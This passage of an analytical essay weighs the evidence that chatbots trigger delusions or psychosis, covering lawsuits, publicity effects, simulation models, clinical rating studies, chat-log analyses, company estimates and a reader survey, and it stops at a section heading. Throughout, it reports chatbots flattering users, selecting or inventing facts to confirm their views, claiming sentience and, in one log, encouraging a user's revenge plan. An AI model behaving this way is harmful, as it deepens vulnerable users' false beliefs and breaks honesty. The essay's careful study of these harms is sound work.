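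Lawsuits can also be counted. The Pulitzer Center notes that seven families sued OpenAI in November 2025. Lawyers tend to take cases with grave injuries and good documents, so the number of suits is a poor measure of how common milder harm is. A complaint also gives only one side's allegations. Evidence presented in court can be much stronger. Court records show, for instance, that the chatbot encouraged the Windsor Castle intruder.

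Adding such totals together would count some people more than once. The Human Line Project puts members in touch with lawyers, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). In Chung and colleagues' sample, 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit. Brooks, for example, appears in the *Times*, in the support group and in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

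None of these counts gives a rate, because a rate also requires the number of people who could have become cases over the same period. Dividing the project's 90 hospitalisations by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in early 2026 gives one in ten million. That figure is meaningless because nobody knows what share of hospitalised users had heard of the project, a support group in Quebec. On the previous section's assumptions, about 3,240 heavy users a year could have a first episode by coincidence alone. The 90 reports could therefore be a small sample of either coincidences or real harm, and their number alone gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

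In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warned that the estimate might change significantly. Unlike a count of cases, this figure has a denominator, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the symptoms, because people who are ill for other reasons also use ChatGPT. To learn about cause, researchers would need the rate among similar people who use chatbots less or not at all.

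### Notoriety bias

Publicity about a suspected harm can also increase counts like these, an effect called *notoriety bias*. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe an extreme example in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009). In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy press and television coverage, it received more than 1,400, about 2,000 times the earlier rate. Some patients may have reacted to the new ingredients, but those reactions are very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

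Reports about chatbots have the same problem. OpenAI released its over-flattering update in April 2025, and the first big press stories followed in May and June, so a rise in reports that summer could come from the product, the publicity or both. Families who would once have described a manic episode now have another name for it, and a website collects such stories.

Sorting cases by the date of the episode, instead of the date of the report, would help to show whether reports rose because of publicity or because chatbots had become more dangerous. If publicity were the main cause, many of the new reports should concern episodes from before the coverage. Episodes should cluster after the change in the product if it made chatbots more dangerous. The result would still be imprecise, since people recall recent events better. Publicity can also make a count more accurate if cases went unrecognised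 before, so the problem is mainly that it makes counts from different periods hard to compare.

### The wave that did not arrive

John Torous did not see the wave of patients he expected at his Boston clinic, which seems to contradict the media coverage. He told Harvard University that reports may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia, and that people in his field generally agree that patients are not coming to hospital saying AI caused their illness.

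His observation is good evidence against a very large effect, because psychiatrists would have noticed without a study if chatbots had doubled the number of first episodes. But it is almost no evidence against a 5% increase, which chance variation would hide even in an area of a million adults.

Waiting for patients to blame AI is also a problem because people with delusions seldom regard them as an illness, let alone one with a cause. At the time of his interview, Torres would have told a doctor that he had a mission to protect a sentient machine. A doctor who didn't ask about chatbots might have recorded only grandiose beliefs. Some people in the press stories would never appear in an emergency department. Brooks, for example, saw a therapist weeks after his episode ended.

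Other clinicians have had the opposite impression. Staff at Vanderbilt noticed a rise before they searched their records, and Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, has treated 12 patients hospitalised with what a news item in the AI Incident Database calls AI-induced psychosis. Journalists have more reason to interview a psychiatrist with 12 such patients than one with none, so Torous's report is a useful corrective even though it is only one doctor's experience.

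### How wording hardens

Sakata described these patients cautiously, saying that the technology might not introduce a delusion but accepts it as true and reflects it back. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) nevertheless has "wave" in its title and refers to a "surge" in cases. The same news item in the AI Incident Database reports OpenAI's estimate of "possible signs" of psychosis or mania as half a million people a week showing signs of "AI psychosis", a phrase that names AI as the cause.

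Retellings sometimes drop qualifications. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* retold the *Times* story and wrote that Torres "had no prior history of mental illness". It omitted that this came from Torres and his mother, and that it referred only to illnesses that might cause a break with reality.

The OECD's monitor made the strongest claim about the Danish review of patient records, whose researchers had judged chatbot use potentially harmful in 38 patients. The monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, which is labelled as AI-generated, states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and suicides. The monitor's categories may have contributed to this. It classes an event as an "incident" if harm has occurred and as a "hazard" if harm only might occur, and neither category fits a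 study that found possible harm in real patients.

Journalists' articles are often more careful than summaries of them. Among the 61 articles whose causal wording Chung and colleagues coded, 33 used "alleged" and only five used "caused". Headlines are less restrained, and the researchers rated 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist. In October 2026 *Futurism* ran a headline stating that, according to new research, chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". In the article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) wrote only that heavy use "can be linked to" severe outcomes. The paper it reported on drew on existing research, so a reader who took the headline for a new finding would count some older studies twice.

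## Formal models and simulated conversations

Allan Brooks's transcript can't show whether a blunter chatbot would have left him less convinced, because nobody can rerun his three weeks of conversation with different replies. Researchers can rerun a simulated conversation thousands of times by writing rules for how the user and the chatbot behave.

### The model, step by step

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of this kind. Its user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulated world they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

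1. The user states a view, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws some facts that bear on the question, such as the day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The bot picks a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
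4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The share of sycophantic replies, π, ranges from 0 to 1. The user starts out 50% certain that vaccines are safe, and the bot draws two facts per round. Each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% certain of the false answer.

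Suppose the user says that she is worried about the flu shot, and the bot replies with a report of a severe allergic reaction. She assumes that the bot is impartial. A fact pointing towards danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so she calculates:

P(dangerous, given the reply) = (3/5 × 0.5) ÷ (3/5 × 0.5 + 2/5 × 0.5) = 0.6

The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which makes the reply weak evidence. A second reply like it raises her confidence to 69%. She passes 99% once the replies pointing towards danger outnumber those pointing towards safety by 12, since 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130. Twelve independent facts would justify that confidence, but the bot chose these facts because of what she had said, so she is partly counting her own opinion as evidence.

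### What the simulations found

With an impartial bot, the settings imply that fewer than 1% of conversations end in false certainty, because of an unlucky run of facts. The rate rises with π and was already significantly higher at π = 0.1. When every reply is sycophantic, the rate reaches one half, because the bot only repeats the user's view and she is equally likely to drift toward either view. She ends up holding the view she voiced first about three times in four.

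Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up facts at random, whatever the user thought. It caused false certainty less often than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above 0, so in the model, agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of making up facts.

Restricting the bot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because the bot could still choose which facts to report. With two facts to choose from, it can find one that points towards danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a bot that picks at random. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, a bot that always selects this way pushes her further from the truth on average. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users would end up certain of the false answer.

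Warning the user that the bot may be sycophantic also helped. The warned user doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate, π, as she goes along. Her rate of false certainty was much lower, though still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell from π = 0.6 upwards, because a bot that flatters constantly is easy to spot. When the warned user talked to a truthful bot, her rate of false certainty was still raised from π = 0.2 upwards. Selected truths misled her more than inventions did, probably because they leave fewer signs of flattery.

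### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulations show that, under these rules, sycophancy is enough to produce false certainty in a user who makes no errors of logic. This is a possible mechanism, but the simulations contain no data on how people change their minds, so they can't show whether real users behave this way, or how often.

The high rates, which reach 50%, also depend on a mistake by the unwarned user. She is one of the title's "ideal Bayesians" in that she reasons correctly, but she wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. A user who understood the bot correctly would have to be right 99 times out of 100 when she first became 99% certain. Starting from even odds, she could therefore become falsely certain in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining effect can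 be small, but argue that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That argument would be fair if 0.1% were a measured rate, but the model's rates depend on settings they chose for plausibility.

The starting belief matters even more. If the user initially thinks there is only a 1% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she almost never spirals, even at π = 1. She hardly ever voices the idea, so the bot confirms the truth in nearly every round. The model can explain how a user who is unsure about something becomes certain of it, but not how an accountant comes to take seriously the idea that he lives in a false universe. It also leaves out the possibility that real users raise an idea out of curiosity, without believing it, and get an enthusiastic answer.

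Nobody knows the right value of π either. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50–70% from another group's tests of leading chatbots. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite a narrower result from the same tests, that chatbots switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed. With no limit on rounds, the unwarned user would become falsely certain about 36% of the time at π = 0.6, but only about 6% at π = 0.15.

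The simulated user is not deluded in the clinical sense, because a delusion resists evidence and she would return to 50% after 12 facts pointing the other way. In this way she is more like Brooks, who gave up his formula after a second chatbot contradicted it, than like a patient with schizophrenia.

### Are ideal reasoners an upper bound?

Real people have some defences that the ideal users simulated by Chandra and colleagues lack, so they won't necessarily fare worse. Chandra and colleagues describe these users as a theoretical upper bound on how robust people can be, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* draws the natural conclusion that real people should fare worse. But the simulated user can't leave, has no other source of information, and, in the unwarned version, gives every reply full weight. Someone who ignored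 the bot completely would stay at 50% for all 100 rounds and never spiral, so they would be more robust than the ideal reasoner, though they would learn nothing. Someone who closed the program after 11 replies couldn't reach 99% either. A trusted friend's opinion with a likelihood ratio of 20 would cancel about seven of the bot's replies, although some of Brooks's friends believed in his formula too.

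People can also do worse than the model. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. The model therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on human robustness. Chandra and colleagues' more modest claim, that we shouldn't be surprised if people are vulnerable, is better supported.

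### ChatGPT's answers to psychotic statements

Researchers can easily test one link in the proposed mechanism, whether a chatbot goes along with a user who writes something psychotic, without putting anyone at risk. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested this on three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make, covering five kinds of symptom from a standard clinical interview: delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. For each statement, they wrote a control of similar length and structure without the psychotic content. They sent every psychotic and control statement once to each version, producing 474 replies.

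Two clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. According to the researchers' data page, when the two ratings were one point apart, the analysis used the more favourable one.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic statements than on the control statements. The *odds ratio* here is the odds of a worse rating for psychotic statements divided by the odds for control statements. Separate analyses of each version gave odds ratios of 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for the paid version of GPT-5. A combined analysis gave 26 for the free version (95% confidence interval 12 to 54) and about 9 for GPT-5.

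Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, misreads the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, as does Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, in an interview there. If 5% of replies to control statements were less than completely appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would put the share for psychotic statements at about 58%, or roughly 12 times as high. That is still a very large difference, and chance can't explain it.

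It is less clear what the clinicians were penalising. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good response: recognising psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging urgency and offering resources. The study did not score them separately, so a reply that endorsed nothing false could still lose marks for not suggesting a doctor. The clinicians could also see which statements were psychotic, and those are harder to answer adequately. The result is strong evidence that ChatGPT handled psychotic statements badly, but weaker evidence that it was sycophantic. In an exploratory analysis, grandiose statements got worse replies than delusional ones, which fits cases reported in the press, such as Brooks's.

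Jutla says that press reports prompted the study. This matters less than it would for a count of cases, because publicity could not change ChatGPT's replies. Like the press reports, the study focuses on ChatGPT, and it covers only single messages. Jutla expects longer conversations to be worse.

### Simulated users in longer conversations

To study longer conversations, researchers often have a second language model play the user. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini in both roles. They instructed the simulated users to show different degrees of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot adapts to a paranoid user. The chatbot's effect on the simulated user shows only how a language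 model playing a person responds, and Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users provide little evidence about human thinking.

Simulations are better suited to comparing products. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater wrote that GPT-4o "claimed consciousness" and told the simulated user to stay with it, while another remark credited GPT-5 with calming the user's more delusional impulses. These remarks were selected, so they don't show how often either model behaved this way. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models on single messages, so any improvement may appear only over several turns. *SimAI* (2026) extends the method to 42 simulated vulnerable users and three companies' chatbots, but leaves open whether the findings carry over to real conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) avoids part of this problem by building its tests from the transcripts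 of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It found that chatbots available in 2026 still showed behaviour typical of those spirals.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. This is now called the *Russo-Williamson thesis*. Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other. Heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be correlated because sleeplessness leads to both, and knowing how chatbots affect beliefs would help to rule that out. Evidence of correlation is needed too, because a real mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another effect may outweigh it.

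A well-known case from heart medicine shows the risk of relying on mechanism. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted death. In a later randomised trial, 7.7% of the patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 3.0% on placebo. Chatbots might similarly strengthen some users' false beliefs while easing other users' loneliness or sending them to a doctor, and we can't work out the net effect from a model of sycophancy.

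The main objection to the thesis is that doctors have established causes without knowing the mechanism. Surgeons were sure by the late 1840s that ether makes patients unconscious, and scientists still debate how anaesthetics work. Defenders reply that doctors need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not how it works, and that an immediate, repeatable effect is such evidence. But this reply weakens the thesis considerably, because if good enough evidence of correlation can also show that a mechanism exists, separate studies of the mechanism are not strictly necessary.

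The thesis is more useful where correlations are hard to interpret, as they are for chatbots. Toxicologists use evidence about mechanisms in a similar way when they have little human data on a chemical. The patient records described earlier don't compare heavy users with similar light users, so they can't establish the correlation. As for the mechanism, Shen and colleagues provide evidence that chatbots reply poorly to psychotic statements, and experiments on volunteers can test whether agreeable replies raise confidence, but there is no comparable evidence that greater confidence leads to psychotic illness.

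### When agreement among models counts

Several models now produce delusional spirals, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The biologist Richard Levins defended this kind of reasoning in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He meant that every model simplifies, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

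Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this works only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all of them may be false, their agreement could come from an assumption they share. It is also hard to say when two models are independent, since models of the same process usually have parts in common. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later defended a more modest claim, that agreement shows a result follows from the models' common core. Researchers still have to test whether that core is true of the world.

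Batista and Griffiths provide a partial check on the model by Chandra and colleagues. Their user can consider many hypotheses instead of two, and their bot gives typical examples of what the user believes instead of the most flattering ones. With the numbers used above, a user who is 60% sure of the false answer would have a 52% chance of rising to 69% and a 48% chance of falling to 50%. The average stays at 60%, so users as a group learn nothing, while an individual who keeps returning to one hypothesis becomes more and more confident in it. The result doesn't depend on extreme flattery or on having only two answers. But both models assume the user treats the bot's replies as unbiased evidence, so their agreement can't support that assumption. Batista and Griffiths's experiment on 557 people tests it better than another model would. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds even less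 confirmation, because it develops the mathematics of the earlier spiralling models.

In both models, the bot responds to the user's current view but takes no account of its own earlier replies. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced fairly severe delusional episodes while using chatbots. On average, the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about half, while the user's delusional messages raised the odds of one from the chatbot by about a quarter. These are patterns over time in a small group of people who volunteered their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so they don't prove causation. But they cast doubt on the claim by Chandra and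 colleagues that sycophancy is the root cause, because a chatbot that stopped agreeing with its users might still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier messages.

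## User experiments, chat logs and surveys

The models of delusional spirals assume that users treat a chatbot's replies as unbiased evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how real people respond to flattery, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. The sycophantic version endorsed the user's behaviour about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other version disapproved of it.

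Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. On average, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Telling some of them that a human had written the reply did not significantly change either effect.

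Because participants were randomly assigned and the samples were this large, the replies almost certainly caused the differences. But the experiments had no neutral version, and Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 1.04-point gap could therefore come from flattery raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. Participants gave their ratings right after the chat, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

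The results somewhat support the assumption that users trust the bot to be impartial. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment flattery had more effect on people who saw their adviser as objective. The researchers measured this impression but did not manipulate it, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had already convinced them.

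### A month with ChatGPT

An eight-round conversation is very short compared with the weeks Allan Brooks spent on his formula. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for 28 days. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at MIT. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

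These assignments made little difference. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging voice, compared with text. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but slightly less emotional dependence on the chatbot. Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which the type of chatbot had changed. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can undo part of the benefit of randomisation. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35.

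People who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. This is the trial's most relevant result for chatbot harm, but participants chose how long to chat, so on this question the trial is an observational study of volunteers. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for that.

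The experiment by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses this problem with a control group. Researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI, and checked every day that they were doing it. They studied people's social lives and whether lonely people come to see the chatbot as more human, so the experiment bears on isolation more than on delusions.

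### From mild effects to psychosis

Feeling more in the right about a quarrel is much milder than psychosis, but the main argument for linking them is that a small change in the average can cause a large change at the extreme. Suppose that proneness to psychosis follows a bell curve, and that the people above a certain threshold, 27 in 100,000, have a first episode each year. If chatbots raised everyone's proneness by a tenth of a standard deviation, an ordinary person would notice nothing, but the number of people above the threshold would rise from 27 to 39 in 100,000, an increase of 44%.

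The same calculation shows that the experimental effect can't carry over in full to proneness to psychosis. The confidence interval for the live-chat experiment implies that the effect on feeling in the right was about 0.6 standard deviations. If proneness to psychosis rose by that much, about 212 people in 100,000 would have a first episode each year, almost eight times as many as before. With over a billion people using chatbots, psychiatrists would almost certainly have noticed such a rise. A sixth of the effect would be enough to produce the 44% increase, but no experiment has measured how much of it carries over, if any.

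The share may be small. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to leave room for people to change their minds and partly to avoid distressing them. Most people are much surer that they are not living in a simulation than they are of their view of a quarrel with a flatmate. The published paper argues that real-world effects could be far more severe, because commercial chatbots also endorse seriously harmful actions. That is a good reason to expect worse consequences when a chatbot persuades someone, but it doesn't make persuasion more likely.

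The difference in exposure could work in the opposite direction. Participants in the month-long trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, while Eugene Torres talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. Neither experiment can rule out a harm that appears only after hundreds of hours, especially if the user also stops sleeping.

A failure to sway volunteers would have been stronger evidence about whether chatbots can trigger psychosis than the success was. Suppose agreeable replies had a 95% chance of swaying volunteers if chatbots can trigger psychosis, and an 80% chance if they can't, since most people like to hear that they are right. The positive result then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A negative result would have had a ratio of 0.25, cutting the odds of the claim to a quarter.

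### Chat logs from people who became delusional

Researchers can study much heavier use by collecting existing conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. The researchers found participants through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists, and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. After reading samples, they defined 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to look for these in every message.

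The model identified delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as ones in which it presented itself as sentient. The paper gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80% of the chatbot's messages. Both are inflated because the paper's broad definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. The 37.5% in which the chatbot attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are harder to explain innocently.

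These percentages also depend on Gemini's accuracy. Its labels matched the majority label from human raters for 78% of a sample of 560 messages. Two researchers checked every message it marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82 of 133. It is unclear how often the chatbot then encouraged the violence, because the paper gives 17% in one place and 33% in another.

Everyone in the sample had become delusional, so the logs provide only one of the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. Suppose 75% of the chatbot's messages to these users were sycophantic. If the rate for similar users who stayed well were 25%, sycophancy would be a plausible cause of the delusions. If it were also 75%, sycophancy would not distinguish the two groups, although it might still harm people who are unusually sensitive to it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they list also occur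 in conversations without delusions. A *case-control study* would supply the missing rate by comparing these logs with those of users of the same age, sex and level of use who stayed well.

A sample like this can still prove that a behaviour occurs. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge. The sample can also show that a factor is not necessary for a delusion. In one of the 19 logs, the chatbot never presented itself as sentient, so people can become delusional even when the chatbot doesn't claim to be.

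Researchers can also compare messages within one person's log. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The paper concludes that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, which is too strong a claim. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely both to express love and to continue the conversation. The paper describes its findings as correlations in its discussion of future work.

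Selected logs are better suited to testing chatbots than to explaining illness. *DelusionEval*, a test built from such logs, has every chatbot continue the same 589 conversation histories, so differences between users cannot explain differences in the chatbots' replies.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Moore's more cautious view that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The study covers a huge number of messages, but any conclusion about people rests on a sample of 19. It also overlaps with earlier press evidence, because some of the 19 had already appeared in well-known stories, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants. The analysis by Mehta, Moore and colleagues, which found that chatbots build on their own delusional messages, comes from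 an overlapping team and uses an almost identical number of messages, also from 19 users. The two papers are therefore best treated as one source of evidence about people.

### What companies count

Chatbot companies have conversations from both users who became ill and users who stayed well. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300.

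That figure is not a rate of psychosis, because "potential" means the conversation could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not it did. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information, so an invented fact in an otherwise ordinary conversation might qualify. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. But the false beliefs included ideas about a romantic interest's hidden feelings, which people form without any mental illness.

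Tangermann's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* misses these distinctions. The article states that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", and the headline presents this as the frequency of AI psychosis. Further down, the article acknowledges that the researchers measured potential harm, not confirmed harm.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is closer to a clinical measure, and it counts people instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives this figure and also estimates that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. Platformer omitted the word "possible" when it reported the 0.07% figure.

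That word matters because false positives can easily dominate a count of something rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's figure. The same error rate per conversation would account for about two-thirds of Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives in order to find enough real cases, but doesn't say how many. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, and a conversation that Claude rated "severe" and a human rated "moderate" would still pass this check, so it is weak evidence that the 0.076% is accurate.

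In both cases the company decided what to look for, built the detector and kept the conversations. OpenAI had outside clinicians review its definitions. Anthropic's team published its rating instructions, so other researchers can apply them to other chatbots' conversations. But nobody outside the companies can repeat either count on the original data. Sharma and colleagues did publish a result that is awkward for Anthropic, which counts against the usual worry that a company will choose definitions that make its product look safe. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Similarly, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice.

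Neither company's figure shows what the chatbot caused. Changes over time could help identify its effects. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion potential rose among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Press stories about chatbot delusions were also spreading in June 2025, which could have prompted worried or curious users to raise the subject with Claude.

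### Asking people about their friends

In *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the number of AI psychosis cases without medical records or company data. He surveyed his readers without telling them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to respond. The main question was whether the respondent or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes. They reported 77 cases in total, because a few knew of more than one.

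Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 contacts

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, reasoning that chatbots had been popular for about a year. ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by then. If the cases were spread evenly over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

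The figure of 150 contacts was a guess, so Alexander tested it by asking how many of the same people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. If respondents had been thinking of only 75 people each, both rates would have been about half their true values. This is good evidence that the figure of 150 is roughly right and that his readers can count their acquaintances.

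Respondents' answers about friends called Michael are no evidence that they can recognise psychosis. People know whether a friend is called Michael, but a friend may hide a delusion, and respondents have to judge whether an odd enthusiasm for a chatbot amounts to one. Mistakes also matter far more for a rare condition. If respondents wrongly applied the label to one contact in 10,000, that would produce 62 false cases, most of the 77 reported. The same error rate would barely change the count of roughly 7,500 Michaels. Chance is a smaller problem, since with 77 cases it gives a range of only about 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 10,000.

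The descriptions that respondents gave suggest that mislabelling was common. Alexander could classify 66 of them, and judged that six did not involve psychosis at all, for instance because the person simply treated an AI as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 as follows:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, before the chatbot | 19 |
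| No such illness, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Strange new beliefs in someone who otherwise remained mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now apparently psychotic | 6 |

The last group makes up a tenth of the 60 cases, so Alexander divided his rate of 1 in 10,000 by ten to get 1 in 100,000 people a year for AI psychosis in the strict sense. With only six cases, chance alone makes any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 240,000 plausible.

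The strict figure may overestimate how often chatbots trigger episodes, because some of the six may have had a psychiatric history that their friends didn't know about, as clinicians suspect of many press cases. It may also be an underestimate, because chatbots may have triggered episodes in some of the 19 people with risk factors, who might otherwise have stayed well.

The survey also can't distinguish psychosis triggered by chatbots from psychosis that happened to coincide with heavy chatbot use. At the usual rate of 27 per 100,000 a year, about 168 of the 623,400 contacts would have a first psychotic episode in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Scaled up to all 77 reports, the strict group amounts to seven people. The survey would have found the same seven cases if one in 24 of those 168 people had been talking to a chatbot heavily while falling ill and a friend had noticed.

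## How weak evidence adds up, and what shared errors do to it

The case reports, the flattery experiments and Alexander's survey are each too weak to show that chatbots trigger psychosis. A *convergence argument* is the argument that such a claim is probably true anyway, because several different kinds of evidence point to it. If one condition holds, a short calculation gives the strength of such an argument.

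### When likelihood ratios multiply

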